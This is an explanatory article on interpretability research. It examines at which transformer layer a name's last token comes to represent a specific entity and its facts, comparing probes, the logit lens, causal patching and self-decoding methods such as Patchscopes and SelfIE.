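# Decoding entities and their attributes from a transformer's hidden states, layer by layer

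## What are entity resolution and attribute recall in a transformer?

Entity resolution is working out which particular person, place or thing a name refers to. Attribute recall is retrieving a fact about that entity, such as a person's birth date or a country's largest city. A large language model needs some version of both to answer "When was Diana, Princess of Wales born?". *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?* (Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024) uses this question as its example because "Diana" could also be an ordinary first name or the Roman goddess of the hunt, and only the princess has the birth date in question.

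The model learns both steps during training, without anyone programming them. Everything between the question and the answer is vectors, which are long lists of unlabeled numbers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers encode. Names and facts are convenient to study because the researcher already knows the right answer. Hussein and colleagues point out that understanding how models store and access facts could also help people correct outdated ones.

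### Tokens, layers and the hidden state

The models discussed here are decoder-only transformers, the GPT type of language model, which produce text from left to right. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the full architecture. This section covers the part needed to trace how a model processes a name.

A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 entries for GPT-2 and GPT-J, two older models common in this literature). Most common words are single tokens, but rare names are usually split into several. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings et al., 2023) gives the example of Pietro Mennea, an Italian sprinter, whose name is split into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea", none of which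 identifies him on its own.

The model then replaces each token with a vector, called its embedding. The embedding of "Wales" is the same in every text, apart from the position information that some models add. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates every token's vector. GPT-J has 28 layers, and the version of GPT-2 that Geva and colleagues study has 48. A hidden state is the vector for one token after one layer. If "Diana, Princess of Wales" is split into five tokens, GPT-J computes 140 hidden states for it.

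A layer does not build its output from scratch. It adds to what is already there:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$, and the two other terms are the contributions of the layer's two parts. (GPT-J computes them in parallel, while most other models compute them one after the other.) A hidden state is therefore the embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel between layers. What one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer removes it, so information from layer 3 may well still be present at layer 20, mixed with much that other layers have added.

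Attention, the first of the two parts, moves information between positions. For a given token, each attention head computes weights over that token and the tokens before it, takes the weighted average of their vectors from the previous layer, applies a linear transformation and adds the result to the token's own stream. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feedforward block) processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

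Any information about the token "Diana" in the hidden state of "Wales" must have arrived through attention, the only route between positions. Information that was in no token of the text, such as a wedding or a date of death, must come from the model's weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes MLPs as often performing the retrieval of facts. Geva and colleagues found, however, that attention heads also frequently encode links between subjects and attributes in their own parameters, so attributing the retrieval entirely to MLPs is at best roughly right.

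After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the final token's hidden state into a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. Pretraining optimizes only this prediction. Hidden states in early layers are therefore close to the input, while those in later layers tend to represent the next token, which complicates some of the methods below.

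### Why a name resolves at its last token

In these models, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. A mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity before the softmax, so those positions get a weight of exactly zero.

If one prompt begins "Diana, Princess of Wales" and another begins "Diana, goddess of the hunt", the hidden state at "Diana" is the same vector in both, at every layer. Adding more layers would not change this, because the words that tell the two Dianas apart come later and that position cannot attend to them. The state may lean toward whichever Diana was more common in the training data, and earlier text, such as a paragraph about Prince Charles's first marriage, could identify her in advance. But when the name starts the text, the model cannot resolve the entity at "Diana", or at "Princess", since there have been many princesses. "Wales"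 is the first position with access to the whole name.

This position is usually called the last subject token, where the "subject" is the entity that a statement is about. Geva and colleagues focus on it because it is the only position in the name that attends to all the others.

The embedding of a name's last token is often unhelpful or misleading for identifying the entity. "Wales" is a country, "States" could be a verb, and "nea" is a word fragment. Before the first layer, the vector for "Wales" in "Diana, Princess of Wales" is the same as in a weather report from Cardiff, so the layers have to turn a representation of the country into one of the woman. This probably takes several steps. Attention in the first layer can only draw on raw embeddings, but from the second layer on it can draw on states that already include information from earlier tokens.

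The architecture allows a transformer to resolve an entity at the last subject token but doesn't require it. Every later token has access to the same earlier tokens, so a model could in principle resolve the entity only when a question requires it. Only experiments can show whether models do this.

### Tokens, entity, facts

The claim that a model "knows who Diana is" by layer 10 is ambiguous. The hidden state at "Wales" in "Diana, Princess of Wales" could record which tokens came before it, single out one individual, or carry facts about her, such as that she was the first wife of Prince Charles.

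These are fairly easy to separate. An invented name like "Brenda, Duchess of Swindon" gives a model tokens to combine and a type of person to associate with them, but no entity to identify. A model can also get a fact right without identifying the entity. "Pietro Mennea" looks Italian, so a hidden state might encode "Italian" from the spelling alone, even if the model hasn't identified the sprinter. A correct nationality is therefore poor evidence that the model has worked out who the name refers to.

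It is hard to separate an entity cleanly from the facts about it. The evidence that a state refers to Diana and not to some other princess is normally a description, and "first wife of Prince Charles" is itself a fact about her. One could reasonably hold that, for a language model, an entity is just the facts that distinguish it from others. Researchers can still use the distinction in practice if they define it by what is being read out. The entity is resolved when a description fits the right individual and nobody else, and attribute recall concerns a further fact that the researcher has specified beforehand.

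Researchers write such facts as triples of subject, relation and object. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) uses the triple (United States, largest city, New York City). Recalling the fact means producing the object, given the subject and the relation. The experiment takes the hidden state at "States", the last subject token, from ordinary Wikipedia sentences that mention the country but need not be about cities. This choice matters because a model could reach the right answer in two ways that can't be told apart from its output. The hidden state at "States" might already carry "New York City" before any question about cities comes up. Geva and colleagues argue for such a process, which they call subject enrichment. Or the state might only identify the country, and the model might look up the city once the relation is given.

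### Probes, the logit lens and causal patching

Three methods for examining hidden states were widely used before anyone tried to have models describe those states. All three have produced results, but they have difficulty in the early layers, where the model presumably resolves names to entities.

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a hidden state. In the linear case it computes $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, where $h$ is the hidden state, $W$ and $b$ are learned from labeled examples and $g$ converts the result into a prediction. High accuracy on new examples indicates that the property can be extracted from the state. Barez and colleagues warn against concluding any more than this, since the model may never use the information, and a sufficiently flexible probe can score well by exploiting accidental patterns. (One standard check trains the same probe on random labels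 and subtracts that accuracy from the real one.)

The early layers add a more basic difficulty because someone has to list the probe's classes in advance. This is easy when the probe predicts which continent a country lies in, but it is hard to see what the list would be for a half-processed name. Two layers up, the state at "Wales" might correspond to the country, a royal title, princesses in general or some mixture that has no name in English. A probe with the classes "Diana" and "someone else" would find the layer at which "Diana" becomes the prediction, but it would not show what the states before that layer represent. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also object that a fixed set of classes may not be expressive enough to describe the process.

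The *logit lens* needs no training. It skips the remaining layers and multiplies an intermediate hidden state directly by the unembedding matrix, which gives a ranking of next tokens at that layer. Its weakness is that the unembedding matrix is tuned to the final layer's states. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the lens fails to produce plausible predictions for some models, including GPT-Neo and BLOOM, and that its outputs are hard to interpret even where it seems to work, because the representation of features changes from layer to layer.

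That paper's remedy is a trained correction for each layer. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared methods for recovering the next token on four models of 6 to 13 billion parameters, every method, including their own, did badly in the first ten layers, where the trained correction was only slightly ahead. They had expected this because they thought these layers were still putting the input together. The Jacobian lens, a 2026 variant, weights a hidden state by its average effect on the model's later outputs. According to Barez and colleagues, it is most informative between roughly 38 and 92 percent of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, and noisy before that.

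Better calibration would not fix two further problems the lens has with names. It estimates the next token, which after "Diana, Princess of Wales" is quite likely a comma, and it returns single tokens, whereas most names take several. It can still reveal information about an entity. At layer 40 of 48 in GPT-2, Geva and colleagues found "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark" among the top tokens for "Iron Man", but that layer is far above the ones discussed here.

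*Causal patching* overwrites a hidden state during a model's run and measures how the output changes. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses a version with three runs. In the first, the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The second adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, and the model tends to stop predicting "Seattle". The third keeps the noise but restores a single hidden state, at one position and one layer, to its value from the first run. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that state matters to the output.

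Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered GPT-2 XL's probability for the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one hidden state, at the last subject token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. This is fairly direct evidence that the model does substantial processing of a name at the name's last token, rather than leaving it all to later positions.

The experiment cannot show what the restored state contains. The state might hold "Seattle", identify the Space Needle with later layers supplying the city, or hold little more than the assembled tokens of the name. Any of these could bring the answer back. Meng and colleagues narrowed the possibilities somewhat by also freezing the later MLP computations at that token at their values from the noisy run. The lowest layers then lost their causal effect and the higher ones mostly kept it, so the early states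 evidently depend on further processing to yield the fact, but what they contain before that processing remains unknown.

A method that works in the first few layers and can return words that nobody listed beforehand would help. Since 2024, researchers have tried to get those words from the model itself by inserting one of its hidden states into a second prompt that calls for a description. Information is *decodable* from a hidden state if a stated procedure recovers it, but the state need not store it explicitly and the model need not use it. The question is at what depth the tokens of the name, the entity it refers to, and the facts about that entity each become decodable at the last subject token.

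## How is a hidden state turned into a description, and what does success show?

A model that can complete "The largest city in the United States is" may also be able to do so when a single vector replaces the country's name. Patchscopes, a framework by Ghandeharioun and colleagues, builds on this possibility. The researcher runs a model on one text and copies a hidden state. During a second run on a different text, the researcher replaces one token's hidden state with the copy, then reads the text the model generates. When both runs use the same model, this is self-decoding, since the model puts one of its own hidden states into words.

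### The procedure

Four choices pick out the state to inspect: a source prompt $S$, a position $i$ in it, a model $M$ and a source layer $\ell$. An example would be "Diana, Princess of Wales", the position of "Wales", the chat model Vicuna 13B, and layer 6. Five more choices fix how to read the state: a target prompt $T$, a position $i^*$ in it, a mapping $f$, a target model $M^*$ and a target layer $\ell^*$. Ghandeharioun and colleagues call one setting of these five a Patchscope. The procedure has four steps:

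1. Run $M$ on $S$ and save the hidden state $h_i^\ell$.
2. Apply $f$ to it. In most of their experiments $f$ is the identity, so the vector stays as it is.
3. Run $M^*$ on $T$ up to layer $\ell^*$.
4. Replace the state at position $i^*$ and continue from that layer upward:

$$\bar h_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f(h_i^\ell)$$

The bar marks a state from the target run. The replacement stays in place during generation, so every later token can attend to the inserted state.

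Several older methods are special cases of this scheme. The logit lens sets $f$ to the identity and inserts the state at the last layer, where the target prompt no longer matters. The tuned lens does the same with a trained $f$. Meng and colleagues' version of causal patching uses the source prompt with added noise as the target prompt. Ghandeharioun and colleagues' main addition was the freedom to write a target prompt that elicits particular information.

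### What to ask

The description prompt for names lists three examples, "Syria: Country in the Middle East", "Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor" and "Samsung: South Korean multinational major appliance and consumer electronics corporation", separated by commas, and ends with an "x" that has no description. The three entities were chosen at random, and their descriptions come from Wikipedia. The inserted hidden state overwrites the placeholder "x", so a model that continues the pattern will describe whatever that state represents.

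For facts they use a relational prompt with no worked examples. It states the relation and puts x in place of the subject, as in "The largest city in x" or "The official currency of x". The source state comes from an ordinary sentence, trimmed to at most 20 tokens around the subject. In one case from Ghandeharioun and colleagues' conference slides, the source is a fragment about the baseball player Thurman Munson returning to his team, and the target prompt is "In their sport, the position played by x". The model continues with "the Yankees' catcher, was the most important position on the field". The right answer, "catcher", appears in the middle of a rambling clause, and the scoring has to allow for this.

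Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, developed nearly the same procedure at about the same time. Their prompt relies on the model's chat training instead of the pattern of examples used in the description prompt. It contains a user message made up of a placeholder repeated five times, followed by the start of the model's reply, "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". The hidden state replaces all five placeholders at layer 3, whichever layer it came from.

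Decoding with an instruction depends on the model following it. In one test, Llama-2-Chat had to pick one of two given states for an object in a text-based game. The 7-billion-parameter version gave some other answer 27 percent of the time, the 13-billion version 18 percent and the 70-billion version 4 percent. Among the replies that did follow the instruction, the smaller models were about as accurate as the large one. So when decoding fails, the hidden state may well have held the information, and the failure may lie with the model reading it.

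### Where to insert the state

The target layer, where the state is inserted, is the least obvious of the five choices. In their experiments on names, Ghandeharioun and colleagues insert each state at the layer it came from, so a state from layer 6 replaces the placeholder's state at layer 6. The layers above then receive the kind of vector they normally receive. Hussein and colleagues insert every state at the first layer for the same task. For attributes, Ghandeharioun and colleagues try every target layer.

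Same-layer insertion has a cost that shows up clearly when Vicuna 13B describes "Paris Hilton":

| Layer | Generated text | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "y: a type of pasta" | rigatoni, apparently |
| 2 | "Hotels: American multinational hospitality company" | the hotel chain |
| 3–4 | a hotel chain or hotel company | the hotel chain |
| 5–6 | "Socialite and television personality" | Paris Hilton |
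| 7 | "Placeholder for a variable or concept" | the letter x |
| 8–9 | a variable that can represent any number of things | the letter x |
| 10 | "x is a placeholder" | the letter x |

The first row looks odd because the name's last token is only "ton", which the model extends to "tony" and treats as a pasta. By layer 5 the description fits the socialite. From layer 7 on, the model generates an explanation of what the letter x usually stands for.

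Ghandeharioun and colleagues attribute the pattern in the table to what they call placeholder contamination, rather than to Vicuna identifying Paris Hilton and then losing that information two layers later. Replacing the hidden state at layer 7 changes the placeholder's column of hidden states only from layer 7 upward. Below that, the column still holds the ordinary states of the letter x.

This doesn't affect the first generated token. The model predicts it from the final-layer state at the placeholder's position, which depends only on the inserted state and the prompt's earlier tokens, and those tokens can't attend to the x. To generate a second token, the model adds the first one as a new position and runs it through every layer. In the first seven layers, this new position can attend to an ordinary letter x. Whatever it picks up there stays in its residual stream and mixes with what it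 later reads from the inserted state. The x can therefore affect any token after the first, and more so the higher the target layer is.

With the description prompt, it helps little that the first token is safe from the influence of the placeholder x. If the state resembles a complete name, the first token is just the colon that introduces the description, and the informative words all come afterwards. Prompts with more text after the placeholder are worse, because the tokens in that text can attend to the x before any output begins. Hussein and colleagues therefore recommend late target positions.

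The effect varies by entity and model. At layer 10, Vicuna describes James Bond as "Variable representing the number of the film in the James Bond series", which blends the placeholder "x" with the entity. It still describes "Queen Victoria" properly at that layer, and none of the examples that Ghandeharioun and colleagues print for Pythia 12B describe placeholders. They don't know why some models are more susceptible, and leave open whether a different placeholder would help. *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation* (2026) tests placeholders in another task, in which a model works from inserted vectors that stand in for a longer prompt. The choice of placeholder made little difference to accuracy, as long as the token was neutral and consistently tokenized, but inserting the vector further from the placeholder made results worse. This suggests that replacing the "x" with another symbol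 won't help much, although the experiment did not look for contaminated descriptions.

Inserting the state at the first layer leaves almost none of the placeholder behind. *SelfIE*, which varied the insertion layer in the game task, also found that inserting at layers below 20 generally gave higher accuracy. Chen and colleagues suspect that a state inserted later has too few layers left to reach the token that produces the answer. The drawback of early insertion is that the state can differ from the vectors that early layers normally receive. A vector from layer 30 contains thirty layers' worth of additions and is usually much larger than the embeddings around it, so what each subsequent layer adds changes it less.

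In *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) replace the embedding of the placeholder itself, and the resulting description can depend heavily on the scale of the inserted vector. In one example, which they say they cherry-picked, they insert a direction from Llama 3.3 70B's hidden states that is active on event-handling code. The model described it as a small hill at one scale, as a device that detects and reports events at twice that scale, and as a formal meeting at three times that scale. All three descriptions are fluent, so a reader can't tell from the text alone that two are nonsense.

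They fix this by learning the mapping, in the simplest case $f(h) = \alpha h + b$, with one number $\alpha$ and one vector $b$ for all inputs. They tested it on vectors for Wikipedia topics, each computed as the hidden state for "Tell me about [topic]" minus the average over all topics. With plain scaling, Llama 3.1 8B's description matched the right topic best in 1.3 percent of cases. The learned mapping raised this to 79.4 percent on topics it had not been trained on. Only the mapping changed, so a failed description is weak evidence that the vector lacks the information. The learned $b$ adds a complication because it pushes every description in the same direction, regardless of the input.

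*Superscopes* (Jacobi and Niv, 2025) multiplies the vector by a larger factor and requires no training. It does this mostly to the output of a single MLP, before that output joins the residual stream. At "Wales" in the princess's name, one MLP output was decoded as "Tesla, Car Company" before amplification and as "Royalty Title of a Woman" after it. The second description is plausible, but the software tries several factors and keeps the most effective one. A search through enough outputs will eventually find a sensible one, and the same problem comes up in scoring.

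### When does a description count as correct?

Ghandeharioun and colleagues compare descriptions of names with Wikipedia's, mainly by RougeL. This metric finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. It divides the length of that sequence by the length of each text, which gives a precision and a recall, and commonly combines the two as

$$F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

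The measure is easy to compute and needs no judgment, but it does not measure correctness. If the reference text is "American media personality and socialite", then "Socialite and television personality" means nearly the same thing but scores only 0.22, because the three words they share are in reverse order. "American media company", which is wrong, scores 0.50. Over hundreds of entities these errors partly cancel out, so a curve of average scores is more trustworthy than any single score. The authors also report similar trends with a version that ignores word order and with a measure based on sentence embeddings. For Vicuna, the curve rises over the first five layers and then slowly falls. Because of contamination, the fall is weak evidence about what the later states contain.

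Hussein and colleagues use a language model, PaLM 2, as a judge. It receives the entity's name, the Wikipedia description and the generated description, and rates how similar the two descriptions are from 1 to 10. Unlike word overlap, this method can recognize a paraphrase. But the judge can also draw on other information about the entity, so it might reward a true statement that the Wikipedia description lacks. It is also unclear how high a rating should count as having identified the entity.

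The test for attributes is simpler and depends only on whether the correct object appears anywhere in the first 20 generated tokens. Ghandeharioun and colleagues kept only facts that GPT-J produced within 20 tokens when prompted in ordinary text, so a failure can't be explained by the model lacking the fact. They were more lenient about target layers, counting the answer for a given source state as correct if it appeared with *any* target layer.

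This gives the method many chances. Suppose that a useless state still led to the right answer 5 percent of the time, by a lucky guess or because the prompt alone suggests a popular answer. With 28 target layers, and if the attempts were independent, the probability of at least one hit would be

$$1 - 0.95^{28} \approx 0.76$$

This is only an illustration, because real attempts are correlated. The same state inserted at neighboring layers tends to produce similar text, and if all 28 outputs were identical, the rate would stay at 5 percent. The true inflation lies between zero and the illustrated amount. It also depends on the relation, because a lucky guess is much more likely for whether a substance is solid, liquid or gas than for the name of a company's CEO. Applying the same rule to states from unrelated subjects would measure the inflation directly. The paper averages over five source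 sentences per fact, which makes the estimate more stable but does not remove the inflation. It also reports success rates for each fixed pair of source and target layers, which avoid the problem and are highest when both layers are early to middle.

Pepper and colleagues show that the two ways of counting can give very different results. They looked for entities that a question implies without naming, such as Plato in a question about the birthplace of the author of *The Republic*. For each of 500 questions, they decoded the state at every token and every layer ten times. With plain scaling, at least one of these descriptions named the entity for 56.4 percent of the questions. But on the questions where both this method and their trained one succeeded, only 0.38 percent of the plain method's descriptions contained the name. Part of the gap arises because states at tokens before "Republic"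 cannot reflect Plato. Still, someone who picked one state and read one description would almost never find the name.

### Reading a small model with a larger one

The target model need not be the source model. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also inserted states from Vicuna 7B into Vicuna 13B, which might have more to say about them. The two models use vectors of different lengths, and even with equal lengths there would be no reason for the same direction to mean the same thing in both. The mapping $f$ therefore has to translate. They fit an affine map for each pair of layers by feeding both models the same texts and choosing the matrix $A$ and the vector $b$ that minimize

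$$\sum_s \lVert A h_s^{\ell} + b - \bar h_s^{\ell^*} \rVert^2$$

where $h_s^\ell$ is the small model's state for text $s$ and $\bar h_s^{\ell^*}$ the large model's state for the same text.

They first checked whether the translation preserves any information by having the large model recover the small one's next-token prediction. At the best combinations of layers, it did so about 70 percent of the time for the Vicuna pair and 80 percent for a pair of Pythia models. Inserting the state into early layers of the larger model worked best. With the description prompt, Vicuna 13B generally described entities from the 7B model's states in terms closer to Wikipedia's than the 7B model itself did, for both popular and rare entities. The Pythia pair showed no such benefit, but the 6.9-billion-parameter model already gave better descriptions than the 12-billion one.

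The gain for Vicuna is hard to interpret. The larger model may be better at expressing what a state contains, or it may recognize the entity from the state and add facts that the smaller model never learned. Either would increase overlap with Wikipedia. The 7B model's own description, though less fluent, is probably safer evidence of what that model has learned. The translation also needs training data, so the method loses one of its advantages over probes. These results cover only pairs of models from one family, and Ghandeharioun and colleagues leave mappings between unrelated models to future work.

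### What a correct answer shows

The second run receives one vector from the sentence about the United States and has no other access to the source prompt. Ghandeharioun and colleagues stress this isolation, but they also note that the layers above the insertion point go on computing and can add information. A correct answer therefore does not guarantee that the state contained the whole answer.

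If the state at "States" yields "New York City", the state may have identified only the country, and the upper layers may have added the city. The added details can also be false. In another example from the conference slides, Vicuna 13B receives a state from the name "Cape Town" and completes "The latitude and longitude of X" with the right country but coordinates roughly 600 kilometers north of the city. The state evidently identified the place, or at least its country, and the model seems to have made up the coordinates. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that descriptions often reflect the knowledge of the model that writes them. Controlled tests are needed to determine whether a given description does.

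Chen and colleagues tackle part of this problem with a relevancy score for each generated word. If a state yields "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", it might contain the whole statement or only the mountain, with the rest following by habit once "Mount Everest" is on the page. The score is the difference between two probabilities of the word $t_j$, given the prompt $I$ and the words generated so far:

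$$P(t_j \mid I, t_{<j}, h) - P(t_j \mid I, t_{<j})$$

The score compares a word's probability with the state inserted to its probability with the ordinary placeholder. "Attraction" is likely after "a popular tourist" in either case, so it scores low, as do other words that merely continue the text. The score can't distinguish a fact stored in the state from one that later layers retrieve because of the state, since removing the state removes both.

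Success therefore shows only that information is decodable with further computation, and the amount of computation depends on the target layer. GPT-J has 28 layers, so a state taken from layer 20 and inserted at the same layer passes through the remaining eight. If the state is inserted at the first layer instead, it gets nearly a full second pass, for a total of 47 layers of processing. This extra processing may decode a fact that the model could not have retrieved from that state in its ordinary run.

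The conclusion about identity is firmer. Nothing in the target prompt points to Paris Hilton, and the last token of her name is a fragment that suggests pasta. If the model describes the socialite from her layer 5 state, it may still have drawn the word "socialite" from its weights. But if it does equally well for many other names with the same prompt and weights, only the inserted states can explain why the descriptions differ, so each state must carry something that distinguishes its entity from the others.

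## At which layer does a name come to refer to one entity?

In the main example from Ghandeharioun and colleagues, Vicuna 13B needs six of its 40 layers to resolve "Diana, Princess of Wales" to one person. Their source prompt is just the name. They take the hidden state at "Wales" from each early layer and insert it into the description prompt at the same layer. The table shows the text Vicuna generates, next to the output of Pythia 12B, which has 36 layers, for "Alexander the Great".

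| Layer | "Diana, Princess of Wales" (Vicuna 13B) | "Alexander the Great" (Pythia 12B) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Country in the United Kingdom" | "Britain: Country in the European Union" |
| 2 | "Country in the United Kingdom" | "Wall Street Crash of 1929: Financial crisis in the United States" |
| 3 | "Country in Europe" | "Wall Street Bubble: The Great Depression" |
| 4 | "Title held by female sovereigns in their own right or by queens consort" | "Wall Street: Wall Street in New York City" |
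| 5 | "Title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales (and later King)" | "Ancient Greek ruler", the first to rule the known world |
| 6 | "Diana, Princess of Wales (1961-1997), the first wife of Prince Charles" | – |

Vicuna's text describes a country for three layers, a royal title for the next two, and then one woman, with the correct years of birth and death. Pythia's first four outputs make sense only as continuations of "Great", the last token of Alexander's name. They mention Great Britain first, then Wall Street and the Great Depression. Alexander first appears in the output at layer 5.

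"Will Smith" takes fewer layers to resolve. Vicuna extends the layer 1 state to "Smithsonian" and describes the museums in Washington. At layer 2 it produces "Smithsonas", supposedly an American rock band, and at layer 3 an American actor and rapper. Pythia first produces the gun maker Smith & Wesson, then "American actor" at layer 2. Ghandeharioun and colleagues interpret such differences as a sign that models assign different likelihoods to the candidate entities and weigh the context differently.

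The paper prints twelve traces of this kind, six for each model. By the paper's reading, the description first fits the named entity at layer 2 in the fastest cases (James Bond in Vicuna, Will Smith and the Titanic in Pythia). The median is layer 3, and Diana, the best-known example, is the slowest of the twelve. The eleven names (Will Smith appears in both models) are all very famous and were chosen as illustrations.

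The layer depends on how specific a description has to be. If it must fit only the right individual, Diana's layer 6 output qualifies, but "American actor" does not. For George Washington, Pythia describes the capital city at layers 1 and 2, "American president" at layer 3 and "American revolutionary" at layers 4 to 6. The first output that fits only him is his name, at layer 8. The change at layer 3 is still informative, because a state that carried only "Washington" would probably have kept producing the city. So one could say the name resolves at layer 3 or at layer 8, and Ghandeharioun and colleagues choose layer 3.

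### From the last token backward

The wrong descriptions in the early layers are of entities whose names begin with the last word of the source name. Vicuna describes Victoria's Secret before it describes Queen Victoria, and Johnson & Johnson before Dwayne Johnson. Pythia describes the concert promoter Live Nation before *Saturday Night Live*, and the Four Seasons hotels before *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

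The likely explanation is that at layer 1 the state is still close to the embedding of the last token, and the target run can only add text after it, so the model writes a common continuation and then describes the result. Ghandeharioun and colleagues say that the processing of Alexander's last token "reflects different entities", starting with Great Britain. The outputs support only the weaker claim that the state does not yet contain enough information from "Alexander the" to rule out Great Britain. They don't show that the model represents Great Britain before it represents Alexander.

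*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026), a paper on questions that take two steps to answer, reports that text decoded from shallow layers can overlap with the target entities by accident. It repeats every insertion three times and reports results with the outputs filtered by sentence similarity as well, whereas the traces above show a single output per layer.

At higher layers, the descriptions seem to reflect more of the name, starting from its end. Vicuna's output for Diana reflects "Wales", then a title, then the whole name. Its output for Paris Hilton reflects "ton", then "Hilton", then the whole name. Hussein and colleagues saw the same pattern in a larger collection of names. They describe the model as processing the tokens in reverse order, but say that understanding the pattern at scale needs further work.

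For many names the pattern is nearly trivial. The state starts out as the last token, so a two-token name has only one other token to add. Eight of the twelve printed traces go straight from the last token to the whole name. Only the traces for Diana, Paris Hilton, Alexander and *Nineteen Eighty-Four* have a step in between.

Two of these four depend on the researchers' judgment. Ghandeharioun and colleagues labeled by hand which entity each output describes and which tokens of the name the state seems to cover. For Alexander's layers 2 to 4 they put "the Great", because of the Great Depression. But "Great" alone could lead to "Wall Street Crash", perhaps because "Great Wall" is a common phrase. At layer 3 of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, Pythia generates "Lions: Chinese professional football club". The researchers connect this with the club Cangzhou Mighty Lions and conclude that the state covers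 "ighty-Four". But *Four Lions* is also a British film from 2010, so the token "Four" might have been enough to produce "Lions".

Even the Diana trace has a questionable coding at layer 4, which is coded "Princess of Wales" although the generated text defines the title of a queen. The change from a country to a royal title is clear without the coding, as is the change from "ton" to "Hilton". These two traces are reasonable evidence for a right-to-left order. The architecture doesn't require that order, since attention in the first layer can reach "Diana" as easily as "of".

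### A test on 400 entities

Ghandeharioun and colleagues also ran the procedure on PopQA, a dataset of factual questions. They took its 200 most popular and 200 least popular subjects, used each name alone as the source prompt, and decoded the last token's state from the first ten layers. They scored the output by its RougeL overlap with Wikipedia.

Since the average score for both Vicuna models rises over the first five layers and then slowly falls, it is tempting to read the peak as the layer at which a typical name resolves. The printed traces suggest a different reading. Four of the Vicuna traces run all the way to layer 10: Queen Victoria, Paris Hilton, James Bond and Dwayne Johnson. The number of these four with a fitting description, from layer 1 to layer 10, is

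$$0,\ 1,\ 3,\ 3,\ 4,\ 4,\ 2,\ 2,\ 2,\ 1$$

The curve for these four names has the same shape as the curve for the full sample, although three of the four were already resolved by layer 3. It peaks at layers 5 and 6 because Paris Hilton is resolved late and placeholder contamination removes two of the names at layer 7. If the full sample behaves similarly, its curve peaks where contamination begins to remove more names than are newly resolved. Without contamination, the curve might have peaked later or leveled off.

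Each of the four names goes from a wrong description to a fitting one between two neighboring layers. If hundreds of names changed this abruptly but at different layers, their average would still rise gradually.

Rare entities score far lower than popular ones, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues expected, since popular entities appear more often in the training data. A low score has several possible causes, most of them unrelated to the layer. The model may never have learned who the entity is, so no layer will produce the right description. A better-known entity may share the name, and a source prompt that consists only of the name contains nothing to indicate the obscure one. Rare names may also resolve at later layers, because the tokenizer splits them into more pieces or because the model needs more layers to find a weakly learned entity.

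To test whether rare entities resolve later, one would keep only those that the model describes correctly when their names appear in ordinary text. One could then compare the layers at which the curves for rare and common entities reach their maximum, rather than the heights of the curves. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used a similar filter in their experiment on attributes, but they describe none for the names. Their result shows that self-decoding works less well for rare entities, but it is little evidence about whether those entities resolve at a later layer.

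The Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters scores higher than the one with 12 billion. The paper suggests, but doesn't test, that the larger model may be biased toward generating output at the expense of processing its input. A less interesting explanation is that RougeL rewards wording that resembles Wikipedia's, so the smaller model could score higher just by keeping closer to the format of the three examples in the prompt. The difference in average overlap probably doesn't reflect a difference in how early the two models resolve names.

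### Layer 5 or layer 20?

Hussein and colleagues report that a name typically comes to refer to one entity before layer 20. Their model also has 40 layers, but they decode states from all of them, insert every state at the first layer and use PaLM 2 to rate the descriptions. They find that the layer varies between TV shows, people and countries, and with the number of tokens in the name. They caution that their dataset is far from an exhaustive description of the model's behavior.

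This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because "before layer 20" is an upper bound and layer 6 satisfies it. The two experiments could still give different impressions of the same model. Ghandeharioun and colleagues stopped at layer 10, so a name that resolved at layer 14 would have a low score in their data. Hussein and colleagues could detect that the name resolved, and could detect it more clearly because inserting at the first layer largely avoids placeholder contamination.

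PaLM 2's rating for Diana could rise when the text goes from describing a title to describing a person, and rise again when a later layer yields a fuller biography. The highest-rated layer would then be later than the first layer whose description fits.

The difference in target layers should, if anything, have the opposite effect. Suppose a state from layer 4 contains all the tokens of the name, but the model has not yet connected them with a person. After insertion at the first layer, the second pass might make that connection, and the entity would then appear to be resolved at layer 4. Insertion at the same layer has a milder form of this problem, since 36 layers remain. In both experiments, the measured layer is the one where the state has enough information to single out the entity. The model may finish identifying the entity several layers later, or only when a question requires it.

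A direct comparison would use the same names, model and judge, and change only the target layer. Until someone runs one, it is hard to tell how much of the gap between "layer 5" and "before layer 20" comes from names that take more layers to resolve and how much comes from the method.

### Other methods and newer models

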